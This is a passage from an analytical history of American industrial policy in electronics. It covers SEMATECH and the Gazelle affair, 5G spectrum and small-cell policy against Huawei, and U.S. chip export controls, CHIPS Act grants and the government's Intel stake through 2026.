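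Kane complained that American companies "think tactically, not strategically", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990). Wilfred Corrigan, the venture's chairman, said that Japanese chip makers had pressured their American customers by announcing price cuts and new factories, though neither he nor anyone else produced firm evidence of sabotage. T. J. Rodgers, the president of Cypress, called the plan "a lousy investment, a sucker's deal". He was right at January 1990 prices, and the companies with most to gain from an American supplier agreed with him. Later that month Intel announced that it would sell memory chips made by NMB Semiconductor, a Japanese firm, and IBM agreed to develop a new generation of memory chips with Siemens of West Germany.

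### The Gazelle affair

Fields wanted the United States to copy Japan's industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries or companies. In 1989 he wrote to the Commerce Department that the country needed "a national religious conversion". By then DARPA was also supporting high-definition television, which members of the administration thought the government should leave to the market.

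Congress had recently given DARPA an experimental power to make investments as well as research grants. In the spring of 1990 Fields used it to put $4 million into Gazelle Microcircuits, a small Californian firm that made chips from gallium arsenide, a faster material than silicon. DARPA did not buy ordinary shares, but it could profit from either Gazelle's first sale of stock or royalties on its chips, according to *Hi-Tech Short-Circuit*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor that took Fields's side. Golden's *Darpa Buys Into Tiny Computer Chips Firm* described the money as a direct investment that could earn the Pentagon a profit.

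News reports emphasised that the deal had saved Gazelle from a Japanese takeover, and critics attacked it as industrial policy. That April the Pentagon told Fields he would be fired unless he resigned or accepted another post. Physics Today reported that the investment had apparently prompted the decision, after months of quarrels between Fields and senior officials. Eleven members of Congress from both parties demanded his reinstatement and called his removal "at worst a major breach of our future economic security". One of them was Senator Al Gore, whose father had sponsored the bill for government reactors in 1956. Fields was not reinstated, and in July he became president of MCC.

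The same White House accepted DARPA's $100 million a year for SEMATECH, 25 times the sum that went to Gazelle. Influential opponents of industrial policy there, including the chief of staff, John Sununu, and the budget director, Richard Darman, objected to the government picking winners and losers. SEMATECH was open to any American-owned chip maker that could pay, its members put up half the money, and it had nothing to sell. Officials and members of Congress called such research "generic" and "precompetitive", which Physics Today (1990) explained as work meant to help the economy without favouring one company or industry. A claim on Gazelle's profits, by contrast, gave the government a reason to want one company to beat its competitors.

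In practice the distinction was less clear. SEMATECH's fees favoured large companies over small ones, and by 1991 most of its budget went to projects with particular equipment makers. The Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program gave research grants directly to private companies. According to Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992), which opposed such spending, the program's budget rose from $10 million in 1990 to $36 million in 1991. The government had to choose these companies too, and the public had no share in any profits. In Britain Tony Benn had defended the government's shares in ICL as a way to get a return on a grant. The Bush administration saw a return on public money as evidence that the government had gone into business. In 2025 another Republican administration took a stake in Intel, a founding member of SEMATECH.

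### SEMATECH and the American recovery

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, membership bound companies to spend more on research that also benefits competitors. Companies tend to spend too little on such research, so this would justify a subsidy. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members spent less because they pooled work that each would otherwise have done separately. This would weaken the case for a subsidy, since companies have every reason to pay for pooled work themselves.

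They compared chip firms' research spending, as a percentage of sales, between 1970 and 1993, controlling for each firm's usual spending, its age and industry conditions each year. SEMATECH membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales relative to non-members. A reduction of 1.4 per cent of sales amounts to about $300 million a year across all members. This supports the sharing explanation. SEMATECH may well have made research cheaper, but on these figures it did not need public money to do so.

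The data covered 71 firms but only six of SEMATECH's 14 original members, because the study left out companies, such as IBM, whose main business was not chips. It also measured only the difference between members and non-members, so it could not show whether SEMATECH had changed what the non-members spent. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later study in a National Research Council volume, described the effect as small and only marginally significant. It understated the significance, since seven of the eight main estimates were more than two and a half times their standard errors. The small number of member companies is a better reason for caution. The results for productivity and investment were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

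American chip makers recovered in the early 1990s and overtook the Japanese in total sales. Some members of SEMATECH gave it much of the credit, and Intel believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million for about $17 million a year in contributions. Irwin and Klenow were doubtful, because at about the same time the dollar had fallen sharply, making American chips cheaper abroad, the 1986 agreement had limited Japanese competition, and microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, were becoming more important than memory. Nobody has separated these effects convincingly, though the shift to microprocessors explains why American companies could recover without winning back the memory market.

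The recovery also undermined the prediction that had made memory chips seem so important. In The Globalist's *Memory Loss*, a former chief economist of the computer maker Unisys recalled a chip company's representative predicting in the late 1980s that Japan would take over memory first, then microprocessors, then desktop computers and finally mainframes. Japanese companies took the lead only in memory, and in the 1990s they lost it, mainly to Samsung and other South Korean firms.

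## 5G networks, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 American officials saw China, not Japan, as their main rival in electronics. The United States no longer had a large manufacturer of radio equipment for mobile networks, while the Chinese company Huawei had become one of the biggest in the world. In response, one official wanted the federal government to build the next mobile network, while others in the same administration wanted to stop cities from slowing down the companies already building it. Both sides said their plan would keep China from winning.

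5G is the fifth generation of mobile technology, and carriers began to install it in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fifth-Generation (5G) Telecommunications Technologies* (2019), engineers designed it to carry more data, connect more devices and respond with less delay. Mobile networks use spectrum, radio frequencies that the FCC licenses to companies, usually by auction. Low frequencies travel far and pass through walls but carry less data. High frequencies carry much more data over short distances, and the mid band falls between the two. High-band 5G therefore needs many small cells, low-power base stations with antennas often no larger than a small backpack, which companies attach to street lights and utility poles. The Ninth Circuit noted in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020) that 5G required thousands of small cells, so carriers were seeking permission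 city by city.

### The Secure 5G memo

Robert Spalding, an Air Force brigadier general on the National Security Council's staff, was responsible for the 5G plan that leaked in January 2018. *Secure 5G* (2018), a set of slides and a memo, proposed one national network using up to 500 megahertz of mid-band spectrum and described it as an "Eisenhower National Highway System for the Information Age". The government would secure the network and lease capacity to the carriers, which would sell service to the public. The network would open in the 15 largest markets within 18 months and be complete within three years.

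Part of Spalding's case was technical. He wrote that phones could receive several gigabits per second on an undivided block of spectrum, but only several hundred megabits if competing carriers split it. Mid-band signals travel far enough for the network to use the existing 4G towers and about 20 per cent more sites. The main obstacle was that satellite companies already used these frequencies. Spalding expected ordinary FCC proceedings and lawsuits to keep the band from the carriers for at least five years, and from some rural areas for seven to ten. A government network could share the spectrum sooner. He listed no disadvantages of overriding local siting rules.

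The rest of Spalding's case was about China. Huawei's share of the world market for mobile radio equipment had grown from about 11 per cent in 2011 to equal or pass those of Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Spalding attributed this to a protected home market, in which China reserved up to 70 per cent of sales for Huawei and a smaller Chinese firm, ZTE, and to an estimated $100 billion of state credit for deals abroad. He assumed that the leader in 5G would also gain a great advantage in machine learning. He cited the interstate highways and Kennedy's space programme as precedents, both of which the government had paid for. He did not mention that Kennedy had left communications satellites, a closer parallel to a mobile network, to private shareholders.

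The plan was less clear about who would own and pay for the network than the news reports suggested. An appendix listed three models: one network secured by the government, one secured by industry, and several competing networks. A person familiar with the drafting told Axios that the real debate would be between government ownership and a consortium of carriers, and that a newer draft took no side. According to the financing section, the project would rely on private capital and add nothing to the national debt. The draft also included a comment from Nokia, and a team chart gave roles to Nokia, Ericsson, Samsung and Qualcomm, all of which stood to sell equipment or chips for the network.

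### The case against a government network

Spalding had predicted strong support from T-Mobile, a cautious welcome from Sprint, and mixed reactions from AT&T and Verizon, but the carriers' trade association, CTIA, opposed the idea within a day. Its president, Meredith Attwell Baker, agreed that "winning the race to 5G is a national priority" and concluded that the government should keep the free-market policies that had won the race to 4G, according to Roll Call's *FCC’s Pai, Industry Criticize Prospect of Federal Control of 5G* (2018). The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, similarly called a government network a costly distraction from the policies needed to "win the 5G future", which he said were releasing more spectrum and writing rules that encouraged private building. Neither Baker nor Pai questioned whether there was a race. AT&T said its own launch was "already well down the road", according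 to TV Technology.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, accepted that Chinese equipment was a security problem but thought a national network would be "expensive and duplicative". He preferred to spend on university research and admit more talented immigrants. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican from Utah, wanted to be sure the plan would not be counterproductive.

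Other critics doubted that public ownership would make the network safer. The Daily Signal's *The Federal Government Shouldn’t Build a 5G Network* (2018), a conservative commentary, argued that a government network would still be insecure if it used Chinese-made servers and routers. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution observed that hackers had broken into many government networks. He added in Scientific American's *Trump Administration Idea for Nationalized 5G Falls Flat* that federal agencies might find it easier to read traffic on a network they owned, and that only Congress could authorise the money. Keith Hennessey, a former economic adviser to President George W. Bush, objected in *Twenty questions for the Trump Team on nationalizing 5G wireless* that the proposal's author was "using China as a model to design a U.S. policy". Lilienthal had similarly compared America's atomic monopoly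 with Soviet industry in 1950.

Tom Wheeler, Pai's predecessor at the FCC, blamed deregulation for the security problem. In 2016 the commission had required companies to build cybersecurity into any new 5G technology, and Pai's commission cancelled the requirement soon after Trump took office. In *Building a secure 5G network without nationalization*, Wheeler argued that the White House was now proposing to own a network because its own regulator had refused to set rules for one. His account is partisan and defends his own record, but he identified regulating the security of private networks as a remedy, which neither Pai nor Spalding wanted. He was less fair about the cost, describing the plan as spending an estimated $200 billion to nationalise fibre-optic lines. Spalding had given that figure for high-band networks and expected a mid-band one to need much less.

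The White House described the documents as outdated and the work of junior staff. Its press secretary said officials had decided only that the country needed a secure network. Spalding left the council that year. In a January 2019 memo, covered by Fortune (2019), he was still warning that Chinese dominance of 5G would allow mass surveillance. That April, Trump said publicly that he had considered a government-led network but preferred to leave the work to private companies. The White House later promised that protection against foreign adversaries "will not come through network nationalization".

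### The small-cell order

On September 26, 2018, the FCC adopted its main deregulatory measure, *Accelerating Wireless Broadband Deployment by Removing Barriers to Infrastructure Investment*. The order's opening paragraph committed the agency to helping the United States win "the global race to 5G". The order targeted local government. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 forbids state and local rules that prohibit telecommunications service or have the effect of prohibiting it. The FCC interpreted this to cover any rule that "materially inhibits" a company from offering or improving a service, and applied that standard to fees and delays.

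Under the order, a city could charge a company for small cells only what it reasonably cost the city to host them, and no more than it charged similar competitors. According to the National Law Review, the FCC presumed that fees of $500 for an application covering up to five small cells, $100 for each additional one, $1,000 for a new pole, and $270 a year for each cell were lawful. Cities had 60 days to decide on a small cell for an existing structure and 90 days if it needed a new one. If a city missed the deadline, the company could go to court with a strong presumption in its favour, but its application was not automatically approved.

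The FCC's economic argument was that carriers have limited money to invest. They have to serve New York or San Francisco whatever the city charges, so high fees there leave less for small towns. A study from Corning, which makes optical fibre, estimated that the order would save companies $2 billion and lead to $2.4 billion of new construction, almost all of it in rural and suburban areas.

Jessica Rosenworcel, the commission's only Democrat, voted for the deadlines but against the rest, which she called "extraordinary federal overreach". She said the $2 billion was at most 1 per cent of what companies would need to invest in the new networks, and that no carrier had promised to spend more in rural areas because of the order. She also noted that the administration's own tariffs would add 25 per cent to the price of Chinese antennas, switches and routers by the end of the year. San Jose had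 already negotiated agreements with three carriers for 4,000 small cells and more than $500 million of private investment, and she feared the order would disrupt them. The order was an unusual form of deregulation, because it relied on a federal agency limiting what cities could charge carriers.

An appendix to Spalding's memo had recommended strict time limits for approvals and the same fees everywhere. Within eight months of rejecting government ownership, the FCC had enacted much of what the memo proposed for local rules. The memo did not prompt the order, though, because the FCC had started the proceeding in 2017.

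Cities and utilities challenged the order in court, as did carriers, who argued that it should have gone further. In August 2020 the Ninth Circuit upheld the fee limits and the deadlines. It struck down the requirements that local rules about appearance be "objective" and no stricter for small cells than for other infrastructure. Judge Daniel Bress would also have struck down the fee limits, because he thought the FCC had not explained how every fee above cost amounted to a ban on service. The majority relied partly on the deference that courts then owed to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so a similar order would be harder to defend in court today.

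### Excluding Huawei and ZTE

Members of Congress had worried about Chinese equipment since well before the leak. In December 2017 eighteen members of the two intelligence committees wrote to the FCC about a possible partnership between Huawei and AT&T, citing Huawei's links to the Communist Party and Chinese intelligence. They were worried about spying, which would have been a danger even if the United States had been far ahead in 5G. The idea of a race therefore had less influence on the exclusion of Chinese firms than on the small-cell order.

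The defence authorisation law for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) connects the ban with a new national security strategy that treated China's economic rise as a military threat. On May 15, 2019, Trump signed an order letting the Commerce Department review transactions in foreign communications technology. The department also restricted American exports to Huawei, and those restrictions later cut the company off from advanced chips. In 2020 the FCC designated Huawei and ZTE as threats to national security. Congress required carriers that received federal subsidies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment and offered to pay smaller carriers for replacing it.

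The large carriers had little to remove, since informal restrictions had already kept Huawei out of their networks. Most of the equipment belonged to small, often rural carriers that had bought it because it was cheap. Congress provided $1.9 billion to replace it, but the FCC estimated the cost at $4.98 billion, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding* (2024). Carriers were therefore legally required to replace the equipment but, for several years, had funding for less than two-fifths of the cost. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion from the Treasury, as the Benton Institute's *FCC Anounces Additional Congressional Funding* explains.

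The FCC took out the loan in March 2025. It repaid it in September 2026 with money from a spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The replacement work has been slow. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported in June that carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 six months earlier, and that most of the others had received more time.

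### Two more proposals for public ownership

Excluding Huawei left the United States dependent on two European suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson. In a speech in February 2020, Attorney General William Barr suggested that the United States take a controlling stake in one or both, either directly or through a consortium of American and allied companies. He argued that only these two companies could compete with Huawei and that they needed the backing of a large market. Under a rival proposal, carriers would build open radio networks by combining equipment and software from different makers, but Barr dismissed this as impractical. Larry Kudlow, the president's chief economic adviser, responded the next day that the government was not in the business of buying companies.

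Britain and France had bought shares in their own computer makers when IBM dominated the market. The United States was in a weaker position in mobile radio equipment, with no national manufacturer to support, but weakness alone was not enough for Barr's plan to succeed. The companies in the plan were foreign, and their governments would have had a say in any takeover. The administration could also back open networks, the approach Barr had dismissed, without buying into the companies. In 2022 Congress provided $1.5 billion for research and testing on these networks.

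The second proposal came from the Pentagon, which controls large amounts of mid-band spectrum. In September 2020 it asked companies how it might share its frequencies and how it might own and operate 5G networks for its domestic operations. Press reports linked the inquiry to Rivada Networks, which had well-connected Republican lobbyists and wanted to run a wholesale network on military spectrum. Rivada denied that it was seeking nationalisation. Republican senators and senior House Democrats objected, the carriers campaigned against the idea, and Pentagon officials said they had no plan to run a national commercial network. The Biden administration did not take up the proposal. Instead, the government sold private companies licences for 100 megahertz of former military spectrum for about $22.5 billion, in an auction that ended in January 2022.

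### What the carriers built

The FCC also sold much of the mid-band spectrum that Spalding had wanted for the government. Carriers paid about $81 billion for 280 megahertz of it in an auction that ended in early 2021, and the FCC arranged for satellite companies to receive up to $9.7 billion for moving out quickly. AT&T and Verizon began using the frequencies in January 2022, after a dispute about interference with aircraft instruments. That was a year later than Spalding's three-year goal, but sooner than he had said competing carriers could manage. He had underestimated how much faster the satellite companies would move for a large payment.

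The effect of the small-cell order is harder to judge. CTIA counted about 323,000 American cell sites of all kinds at the end of 2017, 349,000 at the end of 2018 and 396,000 at the end of 2019. The largest increase came in the order's first year, after it took effect in January 2019, but building had already accelerated in 2018 as carriers prepared for 5G. By the end of 2021 the count had nearly stopped growing, at about 419,000. T-Mobile had bought Sprint and was closing duplicate sites, and carriers could put mid-band antennas on towers they already had. According to Converge Digest, one commissioner had predicted in 2018 that the country would need as many as 800,000 small cells within eight years. The order probably saved carriers some money and time, but it mainly helped them build small-cell networks, which soon became less important to them.

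Brendan Carr, the Republican commissioner who led the work on the order, had defended it by saying that China had built 350,000 cell sites since 2015, while the United States had built fewer than 30,000. Most of these sites must have been for older networks, since carriers were only starting to install 5G, and China has about four times as many people. The gap in 5G did later become large. China's industry ministry reported about 3.4 million 5G base stations at the end of 2023, when CTIA counted about 432,000 American sites of every generation. The two counts do not measure quite the same thing, and China's was about twice as high per person. By then, T-Mobile's mid-band network alone reached about 300 million Americans, or nine-tenths of the population.

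### What winning would have meant

The Congressional Research Service described the race to 5G as a competition to lead the technology and capture most of the revenue from it. The United States won the race to launch, because American carriers were the first in the world to sell 5G service, and they did so before the small-cell order took effect. China built far more base stations. Spalding worried most about equipment sales, and Huawei was still the world's largest supplier in 2024, despite the American restrictions.

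Carr wanted the United States to be first because he thought this would bring it the next generation of technology companies, as he believed 4G had done. He cited a prediction by the consulting firm Deloitte that early adopters could gain more than a decade of competitive advantage. The history of 4G supports his argument less than he claimed. The first commercial 4G networks opened in Stockholm and Oslo in 2009, but American companies still built most of the successful apps. South Korea opened a nationwide 5G network in April 2019 and has not gained a comparable software industry. A large home market and existing technology companies probably mattered more than a lead of a few months.

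In April 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics that advised the Pentagon, warned that the United States was concentrating on high-band 5G while most other countries were adopting the mid band. Equipment makers would design for the larger market, so the United States could lead in a version of 5G that few others used. The board's diagnosis was closer to Spalding's than to Carr's, since it blamed a shortage of suitable spectrum more than city permits. It recommended that the military share its frequencies but did not propose that the government build a public network.

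### The race to 6G

Politicians now make the same argument about 6G, which companies expect to introduce around 2030. Congress let the FCC's authority to hold most spectrum auctions lapse in March 2023, partly because of disputes over military frequencies. In July 2025 it restored the authority until 2034 and ordered the government to find 800 megahertz of spectrum to sell. That December Trump signed a memorandum titled "Winning the 6G Race", which directed agencies to prepare to move federal users out of another band so that carriers could use it. No one in the administration has revived the plan for a government-built network.

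Carr became chairman of the FCC in January 2025. That September the commission proposed further limits on the fees, delays and conditions that states and cities can impose on wireless equipment. The administration has since tried to override state AI laws, also arguing that local rules would help China.

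## Semiconductors against China, 2018 to 2026

Huawei and ZTE sold mobile networks around the world but relied on American chips, design software and chipmaking tools. The Trump administration began to exploit that reliance in April 2018, three months after the plan for a government 5G network leaked. Over the next eight years, American officials cited the rivalry with China to justify restricting chip exports, then paying companies to build factories at home, and finally taking shares in Intel.

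### The first trade limits

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The company halted its main operations within a month. Trump lifted the ban that summer after an appeal from China's president, Xi Jinping, and ZTE paid a $1 billion fine.

In 2020 the department went further with Huawei, barring factories anywhere in the world from using American tools or software to make chips that Huawei had designed. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chip maker, had to stop serving Huawei, one of its biggest customers. The satellite rules of 1999 had also covered foreign products with American components, but European manufacturers could avoid those rules by leaving the components out. Chip makers could not avoid the Huawei rule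 in a similar way because nobody could yet run an advanced chip factory without American equipment.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

American factories had 37 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and 12 per cent in 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. The most advanced processors came mainly from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Congress approved a programme of factory grants in January 2021 but did not fund it until the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed on August 9, 2022.

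The Act provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for building and equipping factories, $11 billion for research under the Commerce Department and $2 billion for defence electronics. It also created a tax credit worth 25 per cent of a company's investment in a chip factory. Commerce chose who received grants, but any company that met the rules could claim the credit. The Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost about $24 billion. Congress raised the rate to 35 per cent in July 2025.

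Companies that took grants could not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, or Commerce could reclaim the money. They could not spend it on dividends or share buybacks. For grants above $150 million, Commerce added its own requirements that companies plan child care for their workers and, if profits far exceeded their forecasts, pay the government some of the excess.

In 1990 the White House objected to a $4 million investment in one chip company, but by 2022 several things had changed. A chip shortage had stopped production lines at American car makers, which showed the risk of depending on Asian factories. The 1986 agreement with Japan had protected chip makers at the expense of computer makers, but taxpayers would pay for the new grants, and chip buyers lobbied for the bill alongside chip makers. Foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung could also apply for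 the grants, whereas SEMATECH had admitted only American-owned firms.

The rivalry with China helped as well. Andrew Elrod, whose work Phenomenal World draws on, argues that Biden turned to national security to justify public spending after his social programme collapsed in Congress. The argument had limited success with Republicans. Seventeen Republican senators voted for the bill, which passed the Senate by 64 to 33, but only 24 Republicans voted for it in the House. House Republican leaders opposed it after Democrats announced a separate climate and tax bill. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, voted against it because he wanted the public to receive shares in return for the grants.

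### The controls of October 2022

Two months after Biden signed the Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, restricted China's access to advanced chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises the rules, which covered powerful processors, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips.

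The bureau gave a military rationale, arguing that China would use supercomputers and AI to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to improve its armed forces' planning. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim that September. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Under the older policy, officials could approve more powerful exports as American technology advanced, but Sullivan's goal gave them a reason to keep China at its existing technological level.

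The rules defined a restricted chip by its performance, so Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for China. The bureau restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed another, the H20. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the 2023 changes also extended the licence requirement for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes.

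### Intel's grants become shares

Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the CHIPS Act was a "horrible, horrible thing" and asked it to repeal the law. That August he used the Act's unpaid grants to make the government Intel's largest shareholder.

Intel had fallen behind TSMC in manufacturing and was losing money. ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025) put Intel's loss in the second quarter of 2025 at $2.9 billion. In early August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met him at the White House on August 11, and on August 22 they announced a deal.

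According to a securities filing by Intel (2025), the government would pay the company $8.87 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money that Intel had been awarded but had not received. The remaining $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each. Because the market price was higher, the government already had a paper gain of $1.9 billion (Price and Liedtke, 2025).

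The deal replaced most of the conditions that Intel had accepted in November 2024.

| | Grant agreement, 2024 | Share agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, as Intel met construction and production targets | $5.7 billion as soon as possible, the rest as Secure Enclave payments fell due |
| Public return | Part of any profits far above forecast | Shares, which Commerce could not sell for a year |
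| Recovering the money | Commerce could reclaim grants if Intel broke the terms | Commerce gave up this right over the $2.2 billion already paid |
| Voting | None | With Intel's board, except on matters affecting the deal or Intel's relations with the government |
| Keeping the factories | Limits on selling control of the manufacturing business | A right to buy about 5 per cent more at $20 a share if Intel's holding in that business fell below 51 per cent |

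The government received no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. The new agreement also released Intel from its construction targets as far as the law allowed, so the government had less legal influence over Intel's factories as a shareholder than it had as a donor. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that taxpayers should get shares for their money, much as Tony Benn had when he defended Britain's stake in ICL in 1968. Intel's announcement quoted Lutnick on "reinforcing our country's dominance in artificial intelligence".

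The government had considerable informal power. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the directors and the Commerce Department in April 2026. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists the case as a challenge to an agency's decision. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's report on documents from the suit. According to Intel's notes, Commerce lawyer David Shapiro warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict, and told Intel to consider what the administration's support would be worth, including with customers. In its minutes, the board called the terms unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

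Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge was due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

The investment has been profitable on paper. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the shares at about $61 billion at their peak on June 22, 2026 and $24 billion in early November, still well over twice what the government had agreed to pay. Both figures include all 433.3 million shares, some of which Intel was withholding until the Secure Enclave payments arrived. The government could not have sold at the peak because the one-year ban on sales ran until late August.

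The Intel deal was one of several. In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California, and to buy its output for ten years. The administration also took a golden share in US Steel as a condition of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. In December 2025 Commerce agreed to invest up to $150 million of CHIPS Act money in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking machines. In January 2026 it signed a preliminary agreement with USA Rare Earth that combined loans and grants with shares for the government. That month the Pentagon also announced a $1 billion investment in a missile business of L3Harris, a defence contractor.

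### A share of Nvidia's sales

The Commerce Department blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person, and the administration reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips they could now sell to China, down from the 20 per cent Trump said he had asked for.

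The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The government never published a regulation to put the 15 per cent into effect. Nvidia sold few H20s because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing performance by the government's measure, for a 25 per cent fee. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was among those who accused him of selling out national security. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for most American uses. Chips bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, so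 the fee became an import duty, which the president had clearer authority to impose.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips such as the H200. An exporter had to show that American customers would not wait longer for chips and that its shipments to China would not exceed half its American sales of the same product. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using them remotely. Chinese companies' data centres outside China still faced a presumption of denial.

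The fee created a conflict of interest, since the government now earned money whenever its security officials approved a sale.

### Export rules in 2026

The administration loosened some controls and tightened others. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce Biden's last major chip rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world. But in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, it reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences. In July it moved the United Arab Emirates into a group of countries that can receive more goods without individual licences (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026).

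On November 16 the bureau tightened the rules for overseas data centres. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes new licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Lutnick saw a high risk that chips would go elsewhere. Data centres and chip exporters must also check who owns their customers. The rule followed reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company, had made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China. The rule came just before Trump was due to meet Xi (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026).

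The next day Nvidia revealed that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25 per cent charge on those sales would be about $600 million. The sales made up 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. China had provided 13 per cent of the company's revenue two years earlier. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company's next forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

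The government owns no part of Nvidia, but it influenced who ran the company. Jensen Huang resigned as CEO in November after reports alleging a relationship with a Chinese business associate raised security concerns. Trump publicly called for his return on November 22, and the board reinstated him the next day after input from senior officials, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that officials had given the company assurances. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, and told Nvidia to continue investigating its compliance with export controls.

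### Denying chips or selling them

Supporters of strict controls argue that China cannot make enough advanced chips, so every one it buys adds to what its companies and armed forces can do with AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds this view, as do former officials from Trump's first term, who told Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep". Their best evidence is a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a shortage of money.

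Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the United States wins if the world builds on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and sales to China fund research in the United States. They also argued that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

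The remark, which recalled the opium trade that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century, offended Chinese officials. According to Phenomenal World, they told developers not to buy the H20 and later banned purchases of Nvidia chips. This badly weakened the case for selling chips to keep China dependent, because a seller cannot keep a customer dependent if the customer's government is determined to prevent it. Sales could still earn money and slow the growth of Chinese suppliers for a while, but these benefits are smaller.

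Beijing could also retaliate, since it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that American arms and electronics manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exporting them. After Trump and Xi agreed to a truce, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Federal Register, 2025).

Babic and Wong reject both strategies. They argue that many people can use the same AI model at once, so countries gain more by cooperating than by racing. This argument is stronger for models than for chips, because a chip sold to a Chinese company is not available to an American one. For this reason, the January rule protected American buyers first.

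### Factories, costs and Chinese chips

American spending on building electronics factories was more than five times as high in 2024 as in 2021. TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 and later raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. Intel opened a new Arizona plant in 2025. It had won one of the largest grants but still lacked enough customers, and it delayed its first Ohio factory from 2025 to at least 2030.

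Nobody knows how much of this investment the Act caused. Companies could claim the tax credit for factories they would have built anyway, and TSMC announced its largest increase while Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. A 2020 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a new American factory cost about 30 per cent more over ten years than one in Taiwan or South Korea. The industry was asking for subsidies, so it had an interest in a high figure. In 2025 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5 to 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan.

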